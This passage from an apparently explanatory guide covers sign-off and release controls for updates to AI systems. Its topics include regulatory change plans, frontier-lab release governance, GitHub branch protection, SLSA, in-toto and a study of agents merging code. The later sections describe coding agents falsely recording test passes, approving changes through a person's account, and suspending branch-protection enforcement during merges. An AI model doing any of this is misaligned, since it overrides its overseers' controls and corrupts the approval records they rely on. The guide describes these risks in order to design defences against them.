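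*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update under such a plan. The device, Fibresolve, helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the original's statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient could appear in both the training data and the locked test set. The developers also had to compare the new version with the previous one in subgroups of patients, to confirm that it was not unacceptably worse for any subgroup.

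### How many devices have a plan

Most manufacturers of AI devices don't use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 (5.4 percent) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 72 percent of those plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and the arrangements for notifying users.

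*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share for 2024 alone, when 28 of 168 devices (16.7 percent) had plans. The two counts probably cover different sets of devices, since 794 over three years averages about 265 a year. In both counts, a clear minority of devices had plans.

Dabek and colleagues say the low use may be a missed opportunity and that the barriers haven't been identified. One barrier may be that manufacturers can't describe their next useful change precisely enough to get it approved in advance. The counts don't show how many updates manufacturers made under the plans, or whether patients fared better or worse as a result, so they aren't evidence that the arrangement works, even though it is carefully designed.

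Regulators are nevertheless extending this approach. In August, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). According to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), the guidance covers software but not other kinds of device.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

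The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision. Before selling a system that the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn in use are not substantial modifications if the provider predetermined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

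The main difference from the American arrangement is that the provider carries out the assessment itself for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring. One company can therefore write, approve and apply the rule without any outsider reading it first. Such a company would have to separate these duties itself, for instance by having someone outside the development team approve the rule.

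European medical device law does not yet provide for such predetermined plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that the cost of new assessments often leads manufacturers to sell devices whose models never change. The reform would introduce the plans, but the article warns that they help only with changes a manufacturer can anticipate, and makers of innovative devices often cannot do so.

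The AI Act's high-risk obligations don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Guides that still give 2 August 2026 as the general date are outdated. The Act also generally exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly, so releasing one large change could bring an old system under the full rules.

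### Article 14 and sign-off on releases

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too readily, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The text doesn't require sign-off on every release, though people sometimes cite it as if it did.

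A company that uses AI to rank job applicants may well satisfy Article 14 if its recruiters understand the rankings and can overrule them, even if software automatically released the latest version overnight. A director's sign-off on every version doesn't satisfy Article 14 if the recruiters can't overrule a ranking. Article 14 does require two people to verify certain biometric identifications, but they confirm a particular match before anyone acts on it rather than approve a new version of the software.

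Other parts of the Act do concern releases. Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system with procedures for managing modifications. A company could meet that requirement by having a person sign off each change, but the Act doesn't prescribe this. If a new version removed the recruiters' power to overrule a ranking, the change would affect compliance with Article 14, which covers human oversight. The provider would then need a new assessment unless it had planned the change in the first assessment. A reviewer might notice the missing control, and an automated test that tried to overrule a ranking would detect it.

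The shop's assistant is probably not high-risk, so none of these obligations would apply to it. A company may still have good reasons to sign off on its releases, but it shouldn't give Article 14 as the reason.

### Independent validation in American banks

American bank supervisors have long expected *independent validation*, in which people who did not build a model examine its assumptions, data and results. For 15 years the main text was SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter. It called for "effective challenge" by informed people who could get a model changed, and for validation of material changes as well as new models.

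The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which also supervise banks, joined in issuing the new guidance and withdrew the old, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains. RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which summarizes the new text, still lists effective independent challenge among its main points. Validation and monitoring should fit each model's complexity, purpose and exposure.

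The new guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, according to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A bank therefore has to consider it when retraining a conventional credit-scoring model, but not when rewriting a chatbot's prompt. In *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the FDIC says it expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, and they plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

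Validation also differs from sign-off, because a validator reports how well a model works and where it fails, while somebody else may decide whether to use it. That division could suit a standing rule well. Independent validators could examine the rule and its tests before the first update, then check a sample of later updates to see whether the team followed the rule.

### Small losses that add up

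A standing rule can let a system get steadily worse even when every update passes. Suppose the rule for the patient monitor again allowed a loss of up to 2 points, but compared each new version only with the previous one. If each update lost 1.5 points and the tests measured this exactly, sensitivity would fall from 90 to 75 percent after ten updates. The monitor would then miss a quarter of emergencies, which nobody would have approved.

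Comparing each version with the original as well would stop this at the second update, when the total loss reached 3 points. The comparison with the previous version is still necessary because, if earlier updates had raised sensitivity to 96 percent, a new version at 89 percent would be within 2 points of the original but would miss nearly three times as many emergencies as the version it replaced. The FDA therefore recommends testing against both.

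The 2022 law prevents a similar decline from one product to the next. Manufacturers bring many new devices to the American market by showing that each is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version the FDA authorised before those changes. Other manufacturers can use the changed version once the FDA clears it in a later submission. When reviewing that submission, the FDA looks at the device's current performance but doesn't intend to re-examine whether each change made under the plan was adequate.

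Neither comparison helps with something the tests don't measure. Suppose the shop retrains its assistant every week and each version gives out 1 percent more in refunds than the last. After a year, refunds would be about 68 percent higher (1.01^52 ≈ 1.68). If the rule covers only the accuracy of answers, all 52 versions could pass. Limiting total refunds to 5 percent above those of the originally approved version would stop the updates in the fifth week, but the shop would have to think of refunds first. Someone should therefore occasionally compare conversations from the original and current versions to look for changes that nobody chose to measure.

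### Tests that grow old

The tests in a standing rule also become less useful over time. New versions become fitted to the questions the shop reuses every week, and customers start asking about products and services that didn't exist when the team wrote those questions. The FDA asks manufacturers about both problems, including how they will prevent developers from learning too much about a reused test set and how they will keep their data relevant as patients and clinical practice change.

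Whoever chooses the new questions can make the test easier. The shop can avoid this by approving in advance a method for choosing questions and setting their correct answers, instead of the questions themselves. The rule would then stay the same when the questions changed. For example, software could draw 1,000 conversations at random from the previous month, and two support agents who didn't work on the new version could decide the correct answers.

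The shop also needs to keep the originally approved version in working order so that it can be tested on the new questions. Suppose that version scored 90 percent on the old questions but only 84 percent on the new ones, because many customers now ask about a loyalty scheme. A candidate that scores 85 percent beats it, yet gives wrong answers to 15 percent of customers. If the rule also sets a minimum score of 88 percent, the candidate fails and goes to a person. That person may well promote it, since it is better than the original, but will also learn that the assistant needs more than routine retraining.

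### A standing rule for the shop's assistant

Advance approval suits narrow, frequent changes with a measure of success that stays meaningful. The shop's weekly retraining could qualify if the rule read roughly as follows:

- **Permitted change:** retraining on the previous week's conversations, with the same base model, prompt, tools and refund limit.
- **Test:** 1,000 recent questions, drawn and marked by the approved method, with separate results for returns, delivery and refunds.
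- **Required result:** at least 88 percent correct overall, no category more than 2 points below either the original or the current version, and total refunds no more than 5 percent above the original's.
- **Release:** 1 percent of customers for a day, then everybody if the refund alarm stays silent.
- **Expiry:** after 26 updates, or as soon as an update causes a serious complaint.

Each separate result needs enough questions to be reliable. If only 50 of the 1,000 questions concern refunds, one wrong answer changes the refund score by 2 percentage points, so the team would have to add more refund questions.

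At $100 each for review and delay, as in the earlier refund example, reviewing 26 updates individually would cost $2,600. The shop could spend half of that on examining the rule and still save money. The rule deserves a longer review than a single update because approving a bad rule may let through a bad change every week, rather than just one.

A useful way to examine a rule is to find the worst change it would permit. If the shop allowed any prompt edit that raised customer satisfaction, an edit that offered everybody a refund would probably pass. Under the narrower retraining rule, the assistant might become ruder or learn a wrong answer that the test questions missed, but the team could not deliberately give it new powers.

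New returns advice wouldn't qualify for a standing rule, because the content changes with each version and measurements may never detect the harm. More generally, "helpful" is much harder to define in advance than the share of emergencies a monitor detects. Regulators are still working on this problem for medical devices. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to assess and monitor devices that use generative AI.

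A standing rule also has to cover changes the team doesn't make itself. If the supplier replaced the assistant's base model, the next weekly retraining would look the same to the shop's staff because the script and prompt would be the same. The release software should check the base model's version before each retraining and, if the version has changed, send the retrained assistant to a person for approval.

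## What an explicit sign-off must contain

The person who receives that retrained assistant could approve it with one click. If its advice later cost a customer money, the record would show that somebody had approved something and when, but not what evidence that person had looked at or whether the version in use was the one they had examined. A proper sign-off has to meet eight requirements, each of which prevents a particular way for a bad version to go live with a recorded approval.

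### Who signs

A sign-off must name the person who approved the change. If "the assistant team" approves it, every member can believe that somebody else looked at it. The engineer on call also needs to know whom to ask whether the assistant's odd behaviour was expected.

The reviewer needs *authority to refuse without penalty*. Otherwise a manager can keep pressing until the reviewer gives in, and the manager's decision is then recorded under the reviewer's name. The shop should write down who can overrule a refusal and require that person to sign for doing so. Penalties are usually unannounced, so a reviewer who delays a release before the Christmas sale may just stop getting releases to review.

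In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report possible breaches. A report about the officer who runs the policy must reach at least one board member. A reviewer needs similar protection for rejecting a candidate that isn't good enough, even when nobody has broken a rule.

*Independence from the author* requires that authors not choose their own reviewers, because they soon learn which colleague approves changes quickest. When a coding agent wrote the change, the person who instructed it should count as the author. Otherwise, that person could approve the work as a neutral colleague. Anthropic requires outside reviewers of its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with anyone there. The shop can't ask that of its own staff,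 but it can exclude anyone whose bonus depends on the release date.

### What the signature covers

The record must identify the exact revision of the AI system's prompt, trained model, base model, tools and data sources. A sign-off for "the new returns prompt" would still seem to apply after someone had edited the prompt or paired it with a different model. Release tools can automatically check that the revision going live matches the one approved.

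The record should also list the *evidence seen*, including which test run the reviewer saw and anything they examined personally. Without that list, the reviewer may say after a failure that nobody mentioned the refund results, while the author insists they were in the folder. The list also protects a careful reviewer from being judged in hindsight, when it is obvious which of 40 small warnings mattered.

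The sign-off must state its *scope*, meaning which customers may receive the version and what the version may do. Otherwise people can treat approval for a trial with 1 percent of customers as approval for a release to everybody. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) notes that a small private deployment may carry substantially less risk than a large public one, so accepting the risk of the small deployment is little reason to accept the risk of the large one.

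Any *conditions* need an owner, a deadline and something that blocks the release until the owner has met them. An approval such as "Fine once the refund alarm works" has none of these, and teams do merge changes with such conditions unmet. If the work would take an hour, the reviewer should withhold approval until it is done.

Finally, the record needs the *time of approval and an expiry*. One date should limit how long an approved version can wait for release, because the shop may change its returns policy in the meantime. Another should limit how long the approval lasts once the version is live. Events can end an approval too. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. It also decides every six months whether to update its risk report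 on its most capable models. The shop could let its approval run until 30 June or until it starts selling abroad, whichever comes first.

### When nobody answers

Silence and missed deadlines must not count as consent, because the reviewer may be on holiday and not have seen the request. Some release tools let administrators choose what happens if nobody reviews a change in time. DataRobot's *Deployment approval policies* describes this setting in a commercial platform for running machine-learning models, which can also remind reviewers every 12 hours, 24 hours, three days or seven days. DataRobot's example is to cancel a model replacement after seven days without a review, which is a sensible default because the current model stays in use.

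In the same system, if an administrator deletes a policy, the software gives a warning and then applies the chosen action to every change still waiting under it. Someone removing old policies could therefore settle changes that nobody has read. The person deploying a model also rates its importance, from low to critical, and a policy may apply only above a certain rating. That person could then avoid review by choosing a low rating, unless the administrator applies the policy to every level.

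If a waiting change would fix a problem, the software should alert a named deputy within the hour rather than cancel the change after seven days without a response. If the current assistant is giving customers bad advice, for example, cancelling the fix would leave that advice in place.

Some teams deliberately let a change go live unless somebody objects, as Meta does with changes its software has classed as low-risk. This can be reasonable, but the record should describe it as automatic promotion with a chance to veto, and shouldn't list a colleague who stayed silent as the approver.

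### What the reviewer should receive

Reviewers can judge only what they are shown, and authors naturally show them the winning candidate and its score. The packet should start with the *purpose* of the change (what should improve, and for whom). The author should write this before the tests run, so that the reviewer can tell intended effects from side effects.

The packet must also show how the system's behaviour changed, as well as how the code changed, since even a one-line prompt edit can alter any answer. The team can run the old and new versions on the same questions and give the reviewer a random sample of the answers that changed. If 5 percent of the changed answers contain a particular fault, a sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one example (1 − 0.95^60). If only 1 percent contain it, the chance falls to 45 percent, and the reviewer would need about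 300 answers to restore it to 95 percent. Because a random sample can miss rare faults, the packet should also include the changed answers where a mistake would do the most harm, such as every changed answer about a large refund.

The packet should also include the *failed and abandoned candidates*. The reviewer can use their number to judge how likely it is that the winner passed by luck, and their faults can be even more useful. If four earlier prompts failed on returned gifts and the fifth barely passed, the reviewer knows to check returned gifts first.

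The author should also list *known gaps in the tests*. *Statement 35* calls for checks before release to cover the whole system, including the code, model and data, so a packet that covers only the prompt has an obvious gap. Even a thorough capability test may underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI treats the result of a single capability test as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities.

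The *rollback plan* should specify who would carry it out, how long it would take, when the team last tried it, and what it couldn't undo.

Objections should reach the reviewer in the objector's own words. At Anthropic, the executives who approve a risk report receive the internal feedback along with it. Before the GPT-4o update, testers told OpenAI roughly that "something feels off". A summary might reduce that to "minor concerns about tone".

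### Questions that only a person answers

Once the packet has dealt with the measurable questions, the reviewer's time should go to the others:

- Do we want the assistant to do this at all, even if it does it well?
- Who loses if we are wrong, and is it fair to put that risk on them?
- Should a tester's vague unease outweigh a good score?
- Which gaps in the tests can we live with, and for how long?
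- Could I explain this decision to a customer it harmed?

An AI model can draft answers to all of these, and the drafts may well help a reviewer. But a draft doesn't commit the shop to anything until someone with authority adopts it. Even Google DeepMind, which has formal capability thresholds, expects its risk assessments to involve some subjective analysis.

### Three meanings of a signature

"Approved" can mean at least three things. It can mean "I read every line", which is possible for a prompt or a training script but not for a model's billions of weights. It can mean "I checked the findings", where the reviewer examined what tests, colleagues or AI reviewers had reported. That reviewer can catch a false alarm or a badly judged warning, but will probably miss a fault that nobody reported. It can also mean "I accept the risk", which is a decision about what happens next. A director can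 make that decision without having read any of the code, provided that somebody competent has.

The record should state what each signer is claiming, because otherwise each can assume that another read the change. Suppose an engineer checks an AI reviewer's findings on the shop's new prompt, and the head of support then accepts the risk. The release tool shows two approvals, although no person has read the prompt. If the record stated both claims, anyone could see this before the release.

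The distinction also helps after a failure. If the reviewer read every line and missed the fault, the shop may need a more expert reader or smaller changes. If the reviewer only checked the findings, the shop should ask why the findings didn't include the fault. If the director knew about the fault and accepted it, more careful reading would not have prevented the failure.

### What a second approver adds

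Suppose 100 harmful changes go to two approvers, and each approver misses 40 percent of the changes they review. If their misses are independent, the second misses 40 percent of the 40 that got past the first, so 16 go live. If the second approver copies the first, the second review catches nothing and all 40 go live. If the second copies the first half the time, 28 go live.

Like AI reviewers, human approvers can share blind spots even if they never speak to each other. Suppose 50 of the changes have obvious faults that each of two approvers misses 10 percent of the time, and 50 have subtle faults that each misses 70 percent of the time. Each approver still misses 40, but on average both miss the same 25 (50 × 0.1² + 50 × 0.7²), compared with 16 (100 × 0.4²) if every fault were equally easy to miss.

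Two approvers with different strengths miss far fewer faults than two with the same strengths. Suppose half the faults are in the code and half are in the advice to customers. An engineer misses 10 percent of the code faults and 70 percent of the advice faults, and a support agent does the reverse. Each again misses 40 percent of all faults alone, but together they miss 7 percent. The shop would gain more from pairing an engineer with a support agent than from pairing two engineers.

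A second approver can also make the first less careful. If each relaxes because of the other and misses 64 percent of bad changes, together they miss about 41 percent (0.64²), slightly more than one attentive approver would. To benefit from having two approvers, the shop should give them different things to examine and have each write down a verdict before seeing the other's. It should also expect more good changes to be refused. If each approver wrongly refuses 5 percent of them, independently, the pair will refuse nearly 10 percent.

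### A complete sign-off

For the change to the shop's returns advice, a full record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approved for a limited release by Moira Keane, returns manager |
| Author | Tomasz Wilk, using a coding agent. He did not choose the reviewer. |
| Power to refuse | Keane may refuse. Only the operations director can overrule her, in writing and under the director's own name. |
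| Revision | Prompt 214, trained model 58, base model of 1 May, tool settings 31, returns database 12. Changing any of these cancels the approval. |
| Purpose | Correct the advice on returning sale items |
| Evidence seen | Test run 903, with 1,000 questions: 91 percent correct, against 88 for the current version. Returns rose from 82 to 91 percent; delivery and refunds each fell from 92 to 91. One wrong answer among 60 changed answers drawn at random. Fourteen candidates tried; the winner kept its lead on 500 fresh questions. One tester found the tone curt. |
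| Known gaps | No questions about gifts or orders from abroad |
| What the signature means | "I read the whole prompt change and checked the 60 answers. I did not read the training script; Ines Roth did. I accept the risk described here." |
| Risk accepted | Some customers may keep goods they could have returned. The shop will take late returns from anyone it misadvised. |
| Scope | Up to 10 percent of web-chat customers, with the same refund limit. A wider release needs a new sign-off. |
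| Condition | Wilk tests the refund alarm by 12 June. The release software blocks the version until Roth confirms the result. |
| Rollback | The engineer on call restores prompt 213 and model 57 together, within 10 minutes. The team keeps a list of affected conversations, because a rollback cannot correct advice already given. |
| Time and expiry | Signed 9 June 2026, 14:20. Lapses if the version is not live by 16 June. Keane decides again by 7 July, or at once if the returns policy changes. If she has not renewed it by 7 July, all customers go back to the old version. |

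Going back to the old version is reasonably safe because the old version will still be serving the other 90 percent of customers. Software can fill in the revision, the scores and the times, so Keane has to write only a few sentences. She knows that two of the scores fell by a point, which may well be chance, and has decided to go ahead anyway.

### A defective sign-off

The same update could also go live on a record like this one:

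| Item | Entry | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| First approver | Assistant team | No particular person decided. |
| Second approver | Tomasz Wilk: "Fine by me if the team's happy" | Wilk is the author, and he is relying on the first approval. |
| Revision | Latest returns prompt | "Latest" changes with every edit, and the entry leaves out the model. |
| Evidence | All tests passed | The entry doesn't identify the tests, and it omits the 13 other candidates and the tester's objection. |
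| Meaning | Reviewed | This could mean a full reading or a glance at the score. |
| Scope | Production | Every customer could get the new version at once. |
| Condition | Sort out the refund alarm soon | It has no owner or deadline, and nothing blocks the release. |
| Rollback | Revert if needed | Nobody is responsible, and restoring only the prompt would leave the new model in place. |
| Time | Approved automatically on 11 June after 48 hours without objection | Silence counted as consent, and the approval never expires. |

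The shop could fix most of these entries by filling in the form properly, but not the last one, because nobody made the decision it describes.

### Who signs for a whole model

When an AI laboratory releases a new model, the change reaches every product built on it, possibly including the shop's assistant. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for deciding whether a model's most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, are acceptable. These frameworks don't cover ordinary faults such as bad advice about returns.

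At Anthropic, internal experts write a risk report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. These two make the final decision on the report and on any release plans that depend on it. The officer's duties also include approving relevant deployment decisions. Because both read the same report, they may both miss whatever it leaves out. The company publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each model, although it also publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Approving a report is therefore not the same as signing off one exact revision.

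Anthropic's board normally learns of the decision afterwards, as does its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of the directors. Both must approve the report in advance only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those that other companies' models already create. Outside reviewers publish comments, but these may come after the decision.

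The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. A Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, so the group cannot block a release by staying silent. The board may reverse a decision, and OpenAI (2025) has said that the board's safety committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. These rules may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new framework was on the way, though OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing one in September.

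Google DeepMind's framework doesn't name a decision-maker. If a model reaches one of the framework's capability thresholds, an external release must wait until "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. The framework automatically counts a model that reaches none of the thresholds as an acceptable risk, which comes close to treating passing tests as approval. Elsewhere, Google (2026) identifies a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section on governance thin and external accountability limited. This seems fair, since a reader of the framework can't tell whom to ask about a decision.

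| Laboratory | Who accepts the risk | Who else the published rules allow to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, when comparison with competitors plays a major role |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designated person | Board |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function" | Nobody named |

People outside the team that built a model can therefore stop its release at all three companies, but most of them are senior executives who are also responsible for the company's commercial results. The strongest check in the published rules is the OpenAI board's power to reverse any decision, though it helps only if the directors learn about a problem in time. Outsiders are also gaining access to evidence. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research,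 Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. These assessors may find a serious fault, but their access does not in itself give them the power to stop a release.

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026). The company's own researchers had raised the concerns behind the decision, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026). This is good evidence that staff objections can stop a release at OpenAI. But if the chief executive had decided to go ahead, only the board could have reversed that decision under the framework.

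## Enforcing and recording sign-off in the release pipeline

Moira Keane's sign-off on the returns advice protects customers only if the release software blocks versions that lack it. On GitHub, branch protection can do much of this blocking. An administrator has to turn on most of its settings, and each leaves gaps that another setting has to cover.

### Required approvals and required checks

Only approvals from people with write access to the repository count towards the required number, so the shop would have to give Keane that access even though she writes no code. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that branch protection rules don't apply to administrators by default. Until the team changes that, an administrator can merge without approval.

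A reviewer can also block a merge by requesting changes. But if the reviewer is away, anyone with write permission can dismiss that review, possibly including the change's author. At the shop, only the operations director may overrule Keane, so the shop should let nobody else dismiss her reviews. Since July 2026, teams can also set this limit in rulesets, GitHub's newer form of branch protection, according to GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026).

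GitHub lets a change merge even if a required check is marked "skipped" or "neutral" instead of "successful". If the shop's refund test skips itself whenever no program file has changed, an edit to the prompt could merge untested. Any person or program with write permission can also set a check's result, so a coding agent could record a pass for a test it never ran. An administrator can prevent this by making GitHub accept the result only from a particular app, such as the one that runs the tests.

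### Changes made after the approval

Suppose Keane approves the returns prompt and Tomasz Wilk, its author, then adds a sentence about refunds. Her approval still counts unless the team has set GitHub to dismiss approvals when the code changes. The Open Source Security Foundation recommends this setting in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, warning that an attacker could otherwise add dangerous code just before the merge.

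GitHub has a setting that stores the set of changes a reviewer approved and cancels the approval if that set later differs. It does not detect changes outside the repository, such as a supplier's update to the base model.

Another setting requires approval of the latest *push* (an upload of new changes) from someone other than the person who made it. Suppose Wilk's colleague Ines Roth corrects his prompt and then approves the pull request. She isn't its author, so her approval would normally count, even though she is approving her own correction. The last-push setting requires someone else to approve it. Some teams use this setting instead of dismissal because earlier approvals stay valid and one fresh approval is enough. GitHub considers dismissal safer for a team worried about unapproved content being added to approved pull requests.

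Using both is feasible. The UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules* require both, along with at least one approval and passing checks.

### Named owners for particular files

So far, any colleague with write permission could approve the returns advice without Keane seeing it. To prevent this, a team can list who is responsible for which files in a *code owners* file and require an owner's approval for any change to those files.

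GitHub's *About code owners* describes several ways this can go wrong. If a line names Keane and Roth, approval from either is enough. If several lines match a file, only the last one applies, so a broad line at the bottom can replace Keane as owner. GitHub skips lines with invalid syntax and doesn't assign an owner who lacks write permission. A typing mistake can therefore remove the requirement for Keane's approval without blocking anything, so the team should have software check the file for errors.

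The owners file also needs an owner, or any colleague could approve a change to it. A pull request can't change its own approvers, because GitHub reads the file from the branch the pull request would merge into. For changes that need approval from more than one owner, GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a newer rule that requires a set number of approvals from a named team.

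### Merge queues

Like the Claude Code team's merge queue, GitHub's reruns the required checks on the latest shared code, but it also includes the changes ahead in the queue. According to GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*, the queue tests a temporary revision that differs from the one in the pull request.

The tests then run on the combined changes, which the reviewers approved only separately. If one change makes the assistant more generous about late returns and another raises the refund limit, Keane might accept either alone but reject the two together. Unless a test checks their combined effect, the queue will merge both.

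The queue can also fail. On 23 April 2026, a fault in GitHub's queue made some merges undo changes from earlier pull requests. It affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories, according to GitHub (2026). Even if a pull request had every required approval, merging it could have left the shared code in a state that no reviewer had approved.

### Making promotion a pull request

Branch protection applies at the merge, when the shop's retrained model may not exist yet. The shop can extend this protection by keeping a small file that lists the exact prompt, trained model, base model, tools and data in use, and having the release software run only what the file lists. Putting a new version live then requires changing the file through a pull request. Keane can own the file, and GitHub dismisses her approval if anyone changes a listed version after she approves.

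The pull request would show the approver only that "model 57" had become "model 58", so it has to link to the test results and the sample of changed answers. The engineer on call should also be able to restore the last approved combination without waiting for the approver, or the sign-off requirement would slow down rollbacks.

### Separate accounts for agents

All these settings depend on accounts, so GitHub counts an approval from Keane's account whether she or a program submitted it. According to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, many developers let coding agents act without asking first, so the agents work with the developer's full permissions. An agent with access to Keane's account could approve its own work in her name.

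GitHub gives its coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, a separate identity. The agent can push to only one branch and can't approve or merge pull requests. It signs its work as Copilot, names the person who requested the change as co-author, and links to a log of the session. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the requester's approval doesn't count towards the required number, so someone else has to approve the change, as if the requester had written it. These limits don't apply to Copilot's code reviewer, whose approvals can count.

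### SLSA's source requirements

Branch protection settings show what a team requires now, but a customer may want to know what the team required when it merged a particular revision into the shared code. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for securing how software is made, added requirements for this in version 1.2.

SLSA's *Source* requirements have four levels. Level 1 requires version control. Level 2 adds a preserved history and tamper-resistant evidence of who changed what, when, and under which controls. Level 3 requires the platform to continuously enforce the organisation's rules. Level 4 requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch.

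SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so two AI reviewers can't satisfy Level 4. If an agent submits a change under its own identity, the plain reading is that two people must review it. GitHub requires only one person to review Copilot's work when a team asks for one approval. Under SLSA, the approval must cover the final revision and applies to only one destination, so approval for a trial branch doesn't carry over to production.

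SLSA allows an organisation to give a "trusted robot" a permanent exception, for instance to update outside software libraries, but excludes robots whose identity or code one person can influence alone. A coding agent that follows one developer's instructions does not seem to qualify.

The rule on *continuity* is the most useful part for anyone checking old releases. If a team switches a control off, even for ten seconds, and a revision goes in during that time, the team can claim the control only from a later revision onwards.

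Level 4 is mainly a defence against an insider who tries to slip in harmful code, and a project with only one maintainer can't reach it. SLSA (2025) called two-party review controversial within its own community. Reaching Level 4 also wouldn't show that the shop's returns advice was good, because SLSA only recommends that reviews cover at least security.

### in-toto's signed records

in-toto is an open framework that checks whether the right people and programs carried out each step in producing a piece of software. The project owner first writes and signs a *layout*, which lists the steps and who may perform each one. The layout identifies these people and programs by in-toto public keys. Each of them holds a matching private key for signing, and anyone with the public key can verify the signature.

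During each step, in-toto creates a *link*, a record of the command and the files involved. Whoever performed the step signs the link. Before the software goes into use, a program compares the links with the layout. The shop's layout could require the training server's key for the model, the test server's key for the results and Keane's key for the review. If Keane hadn't signed, or if somebody had replaced the model after her review, the comparison would fail. This protects the trained model directly, which branch protection can't do.

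A valid signature shows that Keane's key signed the review step, but she may have read nothing. The in-toto specification isn't designed to protect against honest mistakes by people who follow every step, and it assumes that no two developers jointly introduce a vulnerability. If an agent on Keane's computer can use her key, it can sign for her. A later version of the specification recommends keeping the software that makes the records separate from whatever performs the steps, and in-toto users should apply this to agents above all. Storing the key on a device that Keane must touch for each signature would also help.

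OpenFab, a system for producing code with AI, stores human approval in this kind of record. It runs the checks and creates a signed record if they pass, according to TODO Group (2026), an association for companies that manage open-source software. It can also require approval from a set number of people in a group, such as two out of five, and prevents authors from merging their own changes.

### Twelve weeks at Bashi AI

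In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied what approval records show when agents work through people's accounts. Manji is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software, and works with two other engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel to write changes, review colleagues' work, submit approvals and merge code. The agents had no accounts of their own and worked mostly through Manji's GitHub account, which could also change the branch protection settings.

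The study covers 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026, of which Manji links 657 to agents. GitHub's records gave the account, revision and time of each approval, and the time of each test and merge. Saved transcripts of Manji's agent sessions, available from 14 September, showed which approvals and merges the agents carried out. A hand check of 30 matches between transcripts and GitHub events found one error.

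Manji divides the twelve weeks into three periods and counts the merges that had both an approval and a passing test for the exact revision merged. The figures leave out 63 routine updates by a bot.

| Period | How the rule applied | Merges | Merges with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | Administrators could merge without approval | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | Agents suspended enforcement for some merges | 59 | 41 |
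| Enforced, from 3 October | Enforcement stayed on | 273 | 267 |

In the setup period, the required check passed before 379 of the 391 merges, but 264 had no approval from anyone other than the author. In the enforced period, all 263 merges into the main branch had both a passing check and another person's approval, which looked on GitHub like a working two-person control.

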